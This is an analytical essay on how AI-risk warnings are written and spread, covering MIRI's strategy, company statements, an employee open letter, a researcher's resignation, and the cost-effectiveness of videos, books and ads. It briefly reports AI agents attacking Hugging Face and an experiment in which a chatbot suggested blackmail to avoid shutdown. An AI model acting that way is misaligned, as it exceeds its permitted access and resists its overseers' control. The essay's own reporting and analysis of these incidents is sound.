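Howe's main contribution from teaching was a theory of why people don't listen. He thinks indifference protects them from effort and distress, so a clearer argument addresses only the effort. When he made failure less painful in the classroom, his students tried more difficult kinds of writing instead of repeating the essay they had learned in middle school. A researcher who loses a reader's attention is more likely to add another argument.

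Someone new to the field can also notice that "alignment" or "frontier" needs explaining, because they had to look it up themselves, or that a document opens with its method when its readers want to know what happened. MIRI's hiring experience suggests these skills are scarce. Duleba had trouble finding anyone who wrote extremely well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook. She suspected it was easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to explain good writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI. Researchers elsewhere brought in Scott Alexander to rewrite the scenario *AI 2027* in a more engaging way.

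Writers can also damage a text without noticing. A writer cutting a document by a third has to judge which parts matter least, and may be tempted to cut qualifications because sentences read better without them. For example, removing "may" and "the option" from "we may need the option to slow down" leaves "we need to slow down", which is a demand. An editor who doesn't know how long the authors argued over those words will think they are easy to cut. Writers can introduce substantive errors just as unknowingly when they explain a mechanism with a comparison that fits only the part they understood.

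MIRI's safeguards against mistakes are its house rules, work with senior staff, criticism from technical readers, and posts under an individual's name so that the person can take responsibility for any errors. The edited comment under Howe's post is an example of public criticism working. Trial readers can point out confusing passages but usually can't tell whether a passage is wrong.

These checks are weakest when everyone involved agrees. MIRI required its first key hires to share its perspective, and Howe had supported the organisation since its early days. Such colleagues will catch a bad argument for the conclusion, but they have less reason to ask whether the conclusion is wrong. MIRI's best answer to this problem is its wish to have technical audiences put it "on trial", which would help only if some of those readers disagree with it.

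### Who writes for an AI company?

AI companies publish safety reports, accounts of incidents, executives' essays and press statements, and it's usually hard to tell who wrote them. A safety or incident report normally appears under the company's name. The researchers who ran the tests presumably supplied the findings, and communications staff and lawyers very likely read the text before release. But such a report doesn't show who wrote which sentences or who had the final say.

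OpenAI and Anthropic both issued short statements in July 2026 supporting a letter in which their employees called for tools to slow AI development. Neither statement named a writer. In very cautious language, OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded to the same letter by writing that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate "to survive". The difference suggests how much milder an institution's language can be than an employee's.

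Readers can see from the byline who answers for an executive's essay, but not who drafted or cut it, or whether a lawyer asked for a sentence to be removed. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on his personal website. It opens by comparing governments dealing with AI to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree that the hobbits try to rouse in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that a news outlet had the text of an earlier 38-page essay of his before publication. Arranging such early access is typical press-office work, though Amodei may have done it himself.

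Communications departments sometimes contribute by not commenting. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately responded to requests for comment when a resigning researcher accused them of recklessness in September 2026. The first day's coverage therefore consisted largely of the researcher's words.

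A communicator at such a company has a conflict of interest that Howe doesn't, because the employer sells the system the text describes. Both companies were also preparing to offer shares to the public that autumn, and staff who own shares would gain from a higher valuation. A press officer may believe every sentence in a safety report and still prefer "we are strengthening our safeguards" to "we do not know how to make this safe", when both are accurate. The incentive could also favour alarming statements, since some people think they advertise how powerful the product is. MIRI has interests too, because it relies on donations and would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be small, but it has no AI product to sell.

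Contracts can also restrict what employees say. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from voicing their concerns, except to the companies that might be failing to address them. The Hill reported that they asked companies to stop making agreements that ban risk-related criticism. That would protect researchers and also a writer who objects to a misleading report, though the writer is less likely to have seen the evidence.

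### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprinted it in full when it had 1,224 signatures. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole industry. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't use the words "extinction" or "pause".

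Mowshowitz thinks these omissions were deliberate and right. He sees a trade-off between saying more in a letter and attracting more important names, and thinks this one achieved about as much of both as possible. The signatories' individual comments support his view. One signatory at OpenAI said he was not in favour of stopping, and called this the first letter of its kind he found reasonable. Gao, who described a deadly race, signed the same text. The number of signatures therefore shows broad support for preparing to slow down, but not how many employees expect a catastrophe.

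Soares, MIRI's president, criticised the letter clause by clause for "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". He replied that experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation anywhere from 2% to over 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if its engineers disagreed that much. He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because he suspected that the public would think of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while the signatories meant machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was justified. Soares seems right that ordinary readers would miss what the signatories meant, but Mowshowitz also seems right that the signatories would have refused to sign a more explicit letter.

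Reporters then paraphrased the careful wording. Fortune (2026) kept the condition, describing tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the proposal a framework "capable of throttling AI development", which is much more forceful than "pace".

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list from the first day, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Most of the job titles belong to researchers and engineers, but the signatories also include a content producer at Meta, and a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic. Carlsmith, whose six premises set out the case for existential risk, signed as an Anthropic employee. Just under a quarter of signatories withheld their names, compared with six of the thirteen who signed the 2024 letter.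 This isn't good evidence that people had become freer to speak, because the 2024 letter criticised the signatories' employers, while OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this one.

### The resignation and the chief executive's essay

Another signatory was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned in a seven-post thread on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that the people building the technology sincerely think it could "kill us all" before 2030 or so. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also said that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Duleba had written much the same about other organisations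 two years earlier.

Coxon's thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. No press officer had softened it, and no editor had asked him the obvious questions, which Axios did only afterwards. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* relays the interview, in which he said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. His claim that "neither company is acting responsibly" therefore looks more like a judgement about taking part in the race at all than a report of misconduct he had witnessed. Many people who saw the thread will never have seen the interview. He had left before any of his shares vested, which removes one reason to suspect him of promoting the company.

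Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, then replied publicly that Coxon was right about the fear of extinction. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he estimated the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He added that current models posed a low risk, in line with the company's latest risk report, and that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves.

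Hubinger's reply was blunt but careful. He distinguished what "we" believe from what he "personally" thinks, gave a period for his estimate and said which systems worried him. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not agree that Anthropic was irresponsible. A communications department could hardly have made the reply more precise, but it might well have cut his admission that there was no plan.

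Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after the resignation. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that Altman said OpenAI would match this commitment, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay.

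According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on paddo's personal blog (2026), Amodei said in the same week that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Their practical conclusions still differed. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, and he urged researchers to consider whether to carry on with their work or call for different conditions. Amodei wanted to control the pace of development while his company kept building.

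The thread may not have forced Amodei's essay, even though the two appeared close together, because he had signed the July letter and could have been drafting for weeks. He also committed Anthropic to a specific change in the essay, which neither Coxon nor Hubinger could do in theirs. If the evaluators are free to publish what they find, they can compare the company's safety reports with the evidence behind them, which readers outside the company can't do.

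## What do videos, books and advertisements about AI risk reach for their cost?

Coxon's resignation thread reached more than 100 million people overnight and cost almost nothing to distribute. Campaigners can't plan for that, so they usually have to pay to reach people through videos, books, sponsored presenters or billboards. Until recently, they had hardly any public data for comparing the costs of these methods.

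*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch, 2025) is a first attempt to estimate what online videos reach for their cost. Marcus Abramovitch, who helps decide which projects get money through the charitable funding platform Manifund, worked on the estimates with Manifund's Austin Chen. They followed the example of GiveWell, which compares health charities by what they achieve per dollar. Chen wrote that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might fund more of them, so the two were partly evaluating the kind of grants they make themselves.

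### The price of a minute

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute per dollar:

*views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment ÷ dollars*

Abramovitch took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch 33% of a video, unless the creator sent him real figures. His cost figures include the market value of unpaid work and subtract what the channel earns from adverts and sponsors.

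The other three factors are matters of judgement. *Audience* is 1 for a random person in the world, and rises with the viewers' influence, money or talent. Most channels should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience of only the American president might score a billion. *Fidelity* is how much a minute of the video gets across compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If Abramovitch would swap four minutes of a video for one of Miles's, the video scores 0.25. *Alignment* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants people to hear. A donor who wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause.

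Abramovitch set the scores after watching many of the videos and arguing with Chen. For the audience score, he also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Four of them worked in AI safety, and he met most of the rest at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a social evening called Taco Tuesday. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Miles's audience therefore got a 12, while that of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, got a 4. Abramovitch acknowledged that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. The scores make sense for someone looking for future researchers, but a campaign that wants to persuade voters has no reason to give Miles's viewers three times the weight of Rational Animations viewers.

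Good channels got roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The best were AI Species, run by Drew Spartz, and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution, both of which earn money, along with polished videos of 5 to 30 minutes. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which is about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 after Abramovitch tripled it to account for a richer audience. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. On these figures, good videos are much cheaper per minute than either, even though the advertising figures exclude the cost of making the advertisement.

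### A worked example

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the post asked how the model would treat *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, which had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes on it. The film had won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. If the prize covered Shepherd's costs and time, the film achieved about 228 viewing minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality.

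Suppose the film scores 0.5 for fidelity, about as high as Abramovitch went for anyone except Miles, and 1 for alignment. For the same viewers and cost, the film still gets 228 with an audience score of 2, which he gave to viewers on TikTok. It gets 456 with Rational Animations' score of 4, and 1,369 with Miles's 12, which is several times the range for good channels.

### Disputed inputs

Even basic figures, such as cost and viewing time, were nearly as uncertain. Abramovitch put Miles's costs at $1 million over ten years and his audience at 31.6 million minutes, or 32 minutes per dollar. Miles answered that his grants came to about $300,000 and that people had watched his own channel for 46 million minutes. He estimated another 75 to 97 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, a channel about computer science. Together, his figures give 404 to 479 minutes per dollar. Chen explained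 that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, which is reasonable to count. Miles also counted Computerphile's audience without including what its makers spent.

Michael Dickens, another reader, used Abramovitch's spreadsheet to rank the channels by views per dollar, ignoring length and quality. He also made an index from the geometric mean of views and minutes, measuring each channel against the average.

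| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined index |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

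The podcast's position is wrong because the 17 million views counted for it belong to the institute's whole channel. About 12 million of those views went to three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about a million, which would give it roughly 2 views per dollar.

The estimate for Trazzi's TikTok account, where he posts short clips from interviews, varies the most. Abramovitch had estimated 18 minutes of watch time per dollar. Trazzi first calculated 389, using only the grant money he had spent so far. Abramovitch insisted on counting the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid, since otherwise anyone could look efficient by not drawing a salary. With those weeks included and the watch time corrected, the estimate was 160 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. Abramovitch's quality score of 0.1 would reduce that to 16, while Trazzi's own score of 1.0 would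 leave it at 160.

Trazzi also thought it strange that Rational Animations ranked eighth after adjustment, since he considered it one of the two best-produced channels. The channel has spent about $4.4 million. Abramovitch replied that this was more than all the other channels combined, and that it ranked eighth even without the quality scores. Animation scores lower in the model only because it costs more and hasn't brought in enough extra viewers to make up for it. Chen pointed out that AI in Context spent over $100,000 on a single video, against $10,000 to $20,000 for most others, and still did very well.

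Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, objected that the ranking compares new channels with mature ones. Abramovitch preferred to measure what had already happened, because every creator would otherwise argue that their channel was about to grow quickly. Past results are a sensible basis for ranking existing channels, but a donor can't tell from them what to expect from funding a new one. Another reader noted that estimating this would require including the channels that collapsed.

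### Minutes and actions

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) wanted to count the actions viewers took instead of the minutes they watched. One reader compared counting viewer minutes to counting mosquito nets handed out instead of cases of malaria prevented. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations made a video about how quickly viewers could email their representatives using a tool from ControlAI, a British campaign group. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, which at the same rate would have meant 35,000 emails. Trazzi had no exact number, but from talking to people at both organisations he believed it had led to far fewer than 2,000.

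The comparison isn't quite fair to the animators, because Siliconversations devoted the whole video to asking viewers to send the email. But that difference also illustrates Trazzi's point that viewer minutes don't account for whether a video asks people to do something. He accepted that emails are a narrow measure too, since a video might start a career change that takes years.

Abramovitch agreed that donors ultimately want their money to produce thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. He defended minutes watched as a stand-in, arguing that few people have ever acted on a video lasting a minute or less. Spartz supported him by noting that advertisers pay between a tenth and a hundredth as much for a view of a short clip as for a view of a long video. Dickens thought the hundredth minute affects a viewer far less than the first, and another reader doubted that even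 a good half-hour video moves anyone to act. All of this is intuition except the advertisers' prices, which reflect how well a video sells products.

The Existential Risk Observatory places articles in newspapers. Its founder said the group surveys people before and after they see an article and counts those who change their minds. He also estimated 254 minutes per dollar for comparison, but warned that this figure relied on newspapers' circulation and was probably too high.

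80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, started the video channel AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, cost about $160,000 including staff time and had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing by the end of the year. The second, about the Grok chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler", cost $174,000 and had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours, though it had been out for three months less. The first video therefore got roughly 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second 144, though the same team made both in the same style. A donor judging by the first video's results would have expected far too much of the second. The first also got free publicity from 80,000 Hours, which announced it in a newsletter with 500,000 recipients.

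The team counted likes, comments and about 247,000 new subscribers for the two videos together. It did not have good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards, and it hadn't decided what it wanted viewers to do. Its staff guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. The first video cost 11 cents per hour viewed, so the equivalent of one hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

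### The book and the film

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) also reported that interviews and appearances by Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn millions of views, but it didn't say how many copies the book had sold. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in total that year, much of it on work unrelated to the book, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per reader.

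Books may do better than their sales suggest when measured by reading time. Abramovitch estimated that a book takes about 1,000 minutes to read, so 84,000 people who finished one would spend as much time in total as all the viewers of AI in Context's first video. Many buyers don't finish, however. The bestseller list is also a poor guide to how many people a book reached beyond existing supporters, since MIRI (2026) told its supporters that its book might never have made the list without them.

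MIRI wrote this while asking the same supporters to buy opening-weekend tickets for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. In the film, director Daniel Roher, an expectant father, asks prominent people in AI whether he should be afraid. Weiss-Blatt complains that many of them are "AI doomer figures", including Yudkowsky and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade. MIRI's only part in making the film was letting Roher's team interview two of its staff.

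According to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, the film's makers say it sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run. Some of those tickets must have gone to people who already agreed with the film. Even if every ticket holder had watched for two hours, the total would be under 10 million minutes, about a ninth of the viewing time for AI in Context's first video. MIRI said the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass" and hoped that more people would find it on the streaming service Peacock.

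The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, about 70 for every ticket, so most people who encountered the film saw only about two minutes of it. Even those who saw the whole film may not have stayed worried for long. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, an interview with one of the film's subjects and one of its producers, Shapira remarked that many people who hear such discussions agree and leave with something to think about, but then "it kind of dissipates".

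### Paying people who already have an audience

A campaign can also pay to reach an established creator's audience. According to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had a total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with an established YouTuber had 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

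Fellowships try to create new messengers. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley hosted about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate campaigners and someone who used to post about novels, for eight weeks. It required 60% of what they made to concern AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. At the closing event, Spartz described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and then it reached 10 million views. In the cost model, changing the title was free and multiplied the minutes watched. Any loss of accuracy would affect the result only if whoever set the fidelity score lowered it.

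In July 2026 nearly 60 people moved into a Berkeley conference centre for Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp that MIRI partly funded. They lived there rent-free as long as they posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* quotes keltan, a MIRI employee and one of the organisers, as hoping that the bootcamp would get more views per dollar than advertising.

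Most of the participants' videos didn't become popular. The most popular was a sketch about a best friend. A video that debunked claims about data centres' water use had more than 6 million views, but it defends AI against a common complaint, so a donor worried about extinction might score its alignment at zero or below. The organisers would cite Avalon Warren as their success. She had 1.3 million followers for her videos about hair and fashion, and she posted about the attack on Hugging Face. The organisers had not yet done a full review, and they thought the contacts they had made might matter more than the views.

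Viewers need to know who paid for this work, just as newspaper readers need to know who funds an expert. A sponsorship notice can cover one episode of *SciShow*, but it can't easily cover a creator who spends a free month among people worried about extinction and later posts about it unprompted. The bootcamp's organisers said they welcomed videos that argued against taking the risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and found none that did. When she asked about the accusation that the bootcamp was manufacturing a grassroots movement, one participant agreed that it fitted "the technical definition". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose own firm had finished an eight-week course for content creators a few weeks earlier, called the scene a grift that ran on "dark money".

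### Advertisements

The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on an American advertising campaign in February 2026. At Abramovitch's rate of 8 minutes per dollar, that would buy around 64 million minutes, less than AI in Context's first video got for a fiftieth of the money. The advertisements described in *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) don't mention extinction. One tells parents that machines can't raise children and that "we should have a say" in the future of AI. Another tells workers that "our hands built America" and asks for regulation. The institute left out the danger it cares about most so that more people would accept its message.

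MIRI made the opposite choice that November with "Do not accept", a campaign built around a short film by the agency Don't Panic. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. The website, *Do not accept*, lists terms that AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for, such as "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone", and invites visitors to refuse them.

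In *rcc's Shortform*, forum user rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince a newcomer. The film claims that superintelligence threatens everything people love but gives no reason to believe it, and neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. The film's emotion is about human extinction, which nearly everyone already opposes, but nothing connects this to the request to stop superintelligence. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people distrust AI companies, know the idea from *The Terminator*, and respond better if the arguments come later. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because the lack of it suggests that hardly anyone cares.

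An advertisement can't explain Carlsmith's six premises, and Biddulph is right that it doesn't have to if it gets people to the website. But rcc objects that someone who sees no connection between a chatbot and extinction won't look. The website cites plenty of sources for its claims that companies lose control of their agents and break their promises. Its sources for the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone include the 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories asked governments to make the risk a priority but didn't call it likely.

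### Does it matter who delivers the warning?

People close to the field increasingly think they are the wrong people to speak for it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men with rather esoteric signs. It also cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, in which insularity was among the main mistakes they saw in their own community. The critics and the industry also look like the same crowd to outsiders. The video essayist CJ the X, who has advised MIRI, told Transformer that the bootcamp's organisers warn that AI might kill everybody but use it more than anyone else CJ knows.

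Newcomers can also reach people the field doesn't. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow, has an audience that is about 70% women, and she talks to them about AI in terms of their jobs. Creators from outside the field also wouldn't use jargon like "recursive self-improvement". Ladish had to learn from strangers in bars and airports that such terms mean nothing to most people.

But outsiders bring their own opinions. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship and has interviewed Soares, yet he told the Post that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) attacked him over the interview for spreading what its author regards as science fiction. When an AI company runs the advertisement itself, viewers also have to judge its motives. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports on a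 commercial about asking the "hard questions", and viewers may wonder whether a firm that sells AI is raising them candidly or using them as marketing.

There is little evidence that the messenger makes a difference. MIRI's staff have the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they already trust, but they base this on their own conversations with strangers and friends. When Green told his followers to watch AI in Context's second video twice, the team saw no clear effect on its views, though they suspected that it brought in subscribers. They also attributed much of the channel's success to how well its presenter, Aric Floyd, understands the subject, which supports using insiders who can perform. ControlAI's jump from thousands of views to millions shows that established YouTubers have bigger audiences, but not that their viewers found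 the warning more believable, because the presenter, the script and the audience all changed at once.

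## Should an organisation spend on public outreach or on technical research?

A charity that fears an AI catastrophe can spend its next grant on a video or on an alignment researcher's salary. MIRI is a well-documented example because it has put most of its effort into public outreach and into technical research at different times, and has published its reasons for switching.

MIRI's switches between research and outreach were less tidy than its own short history suggests. In December 2025, MIRI told donors that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research. But Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015, wrote in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that most of its work between 2006 and early 2013 was outreach.

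### From conferences to mathematics

Much of that outreach went into the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In mid-2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, offered to buy the Summit, and the sale closed that December. Muehlhauser explains in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that MIRI would have kept running the conference if the sale had fallen through, so the change of direction was partly due to the offer. Most of the proceeds went into a special fund for "Friendly AI" researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*. Friendly AI was MIRI's term for a machine that keeps humane values while it improves itself.

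As part of the deal, MIRI (2013) gave up the name "Singularity Institute" to stop people confusing it with Singularity University. When it tested replacements, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", so a name that told people almost nothing suited it well.

In April 2013, MIRI gave two reasons for doing less outreach: it wasn't clear that more of it would achieve much, and more prestigious institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to warn the public about the same danger (MIRI, 2013).

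MIRI had other reasons for choosing mathematics over further essays on AI strategy. Few people could do good strategic research, and academics often ignored it because it rested on assumptions they didn't share. A mathematician could take an interest in a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. One such problem was the "Löbian obstacle". A consistent mathematical system generally can't prove its own reliability, so a machine that reasons by proof has trouble proving that a redesigned version of itself is reliable. When MIRI posted a draft of another result, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers read it and commented within hours.

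MIRI held five workshops in 2013, which 35 researchers attended. Muehlhauser thought MIRI published about as much Friendly AI research that year as in the previous twelve or thirteen years combined. The earlier output was small, as he more or less admitted, because MIRI had never before concentrated on publishing such work.

Muehlhauser gave talks on superintelligence at two universities and three technology companies and found no sign that they had led to anything, though only about 145 people attended in total. But when he asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI's ideas, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote while on MIRI's payroll. It teaches clear reasoning and doesn't argue for MIRI's mission. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI should do even less direct outreach and more indirect outreach.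 His method had the advantage of starting from people who had acted, but it couldn't show how many others had read the story and done nothing.

### From mathematics to governments

In 2017 MIRI moved to a new, engineering-heavy research programme, and by the end of 2020 Soares reported that the programme had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, then gave a four-step explanation of why MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research.

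1. *Smarter-than-human AI may be only a few years away.* GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median estimate was nine years.
2. *Alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in that time.* Bourgon included MIRI's own research in this judgement.
3. *Humanity therefore needs more time, which would take an international agreement to halt development.* MIRI had previously thought this so difficult that a technical solution looked more hopeful.
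4. *Governments and the public have become more open to the idea.* An article by Yudkowsky in Time was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking those present for their p(doom).

Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought the alternatives were even less likely to. Someone can therefore share MIRI's pessimism about research but reject its conclusion because they doubt that a worldwide halt is achievable.

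A colleague attached a dissent to the plan. This person thought that MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments for government scientists and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical ones for the public.

MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which did its most theoretical research, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it continue as an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Abram Demski wrote that the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that by August he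 had been out of work for over a month. An organisation that reconsiders its research programme loses research time before anyone leaves, and people with rare skills may not be available if it later wants to resume the work.

MIRI continued to do some research. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a new technical governance team, which studies how governments could control AI and check that others are doing so. MIRI also continued a small amount of alignment research.

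### What MIRI wanted in 2025 and 2026

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the governance team, compares four futures. In one, governments regulate about as lightly as they do today. In another, countries hold each other back through sabotage and the threat of it. The team judged that every path except an "off switch" and a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The off switch is the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI projects, which governments could build before they agree that they need to use it.

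In June 2026 MIRI was still calling for a global halt. It had also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who came for the other subjects would go on to read about extinction. This approach is closer to Muehlhauser's indirect outreach than to the blunt warnings in MIRI's 2024 strategy.

MIRI hadn't known whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would fund communications. Its winter appeal raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, including matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. By March, MIRI had 13 people in communications, up from 5.

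MIRI gave up general outreach in 2013 partly because more prestigious people had started doing it, and that reason now counts against some of this expansion. After Coxon's resignation thread and Amodei's essay, MIRI can add little to the basic message that AI might kill everyone. It can add more where few others are working, such as on what a treaty would contain. MIRI seems to recognise this, as in the autumn it published a policy statement by Aaron Scher, a governance researcher, which its three most senior figures endorsed.

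### The case for research

People may do nothing useful with a warning if nobody can tell them how to remove the danger. MIRI argues that a halt would work even if alignment stayed unsolved, just as a town can close an unsafe bridge before anyone knows how to repair it. But countries will only agree to a halt if they can check that others are complying. MIRI's governance team has studied how inspectors might locate AI chips, make sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and test what models can do. MIRI's argument therefore depends on research, though on chips and treaties instead of alignment.

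Poor outreach is also hard to undo. Before MIRI changed its name, some of its sympathisers complained that academics lumped it together with Singularity University and dismissed both. A scientist who has decided that a subject is for cranks may not look at it again for years. On the other hand, if an organisation stays quiet, films and AI companies will still explain the subject to the public. First impressions can also fade. A decade after MIRI gave up on impressing the public, senators' staff were taking notes on the risk of extinction, mostly because of ChatGPT. But an organisation can't plan on an event like that to repair its reputation.

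People who would ignore a campaigner may pay attention to technical work, as Gowers's comment suggests. Outreach groups can reply that they can rely on the credibility of respected researchers instead of earning their own. Bourgon thought that public statements by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, were pivotal in 2023, and both men owed their standing to building AI. But while Hinton's support lends weight to the claim that extinction is worth worrying about, it doesn't extend to MIRI's much stronger claim that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, since his own estimate of the risk is far lower.

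### The case for outreach

Alignment research helps only if it is finished before superintelligence arrives. Suppose that solving alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years, that the field supplies 100 a year, and that superintelligence is six years away. Hiring ten more researchers would raise the total from 600 to 660, which is still too few. A treaty that delayed superintelligence by four years would give the field enough time to finish. But if alignment takes only 650 researcher-years, the ten extra researchers would be enough without a treaty.

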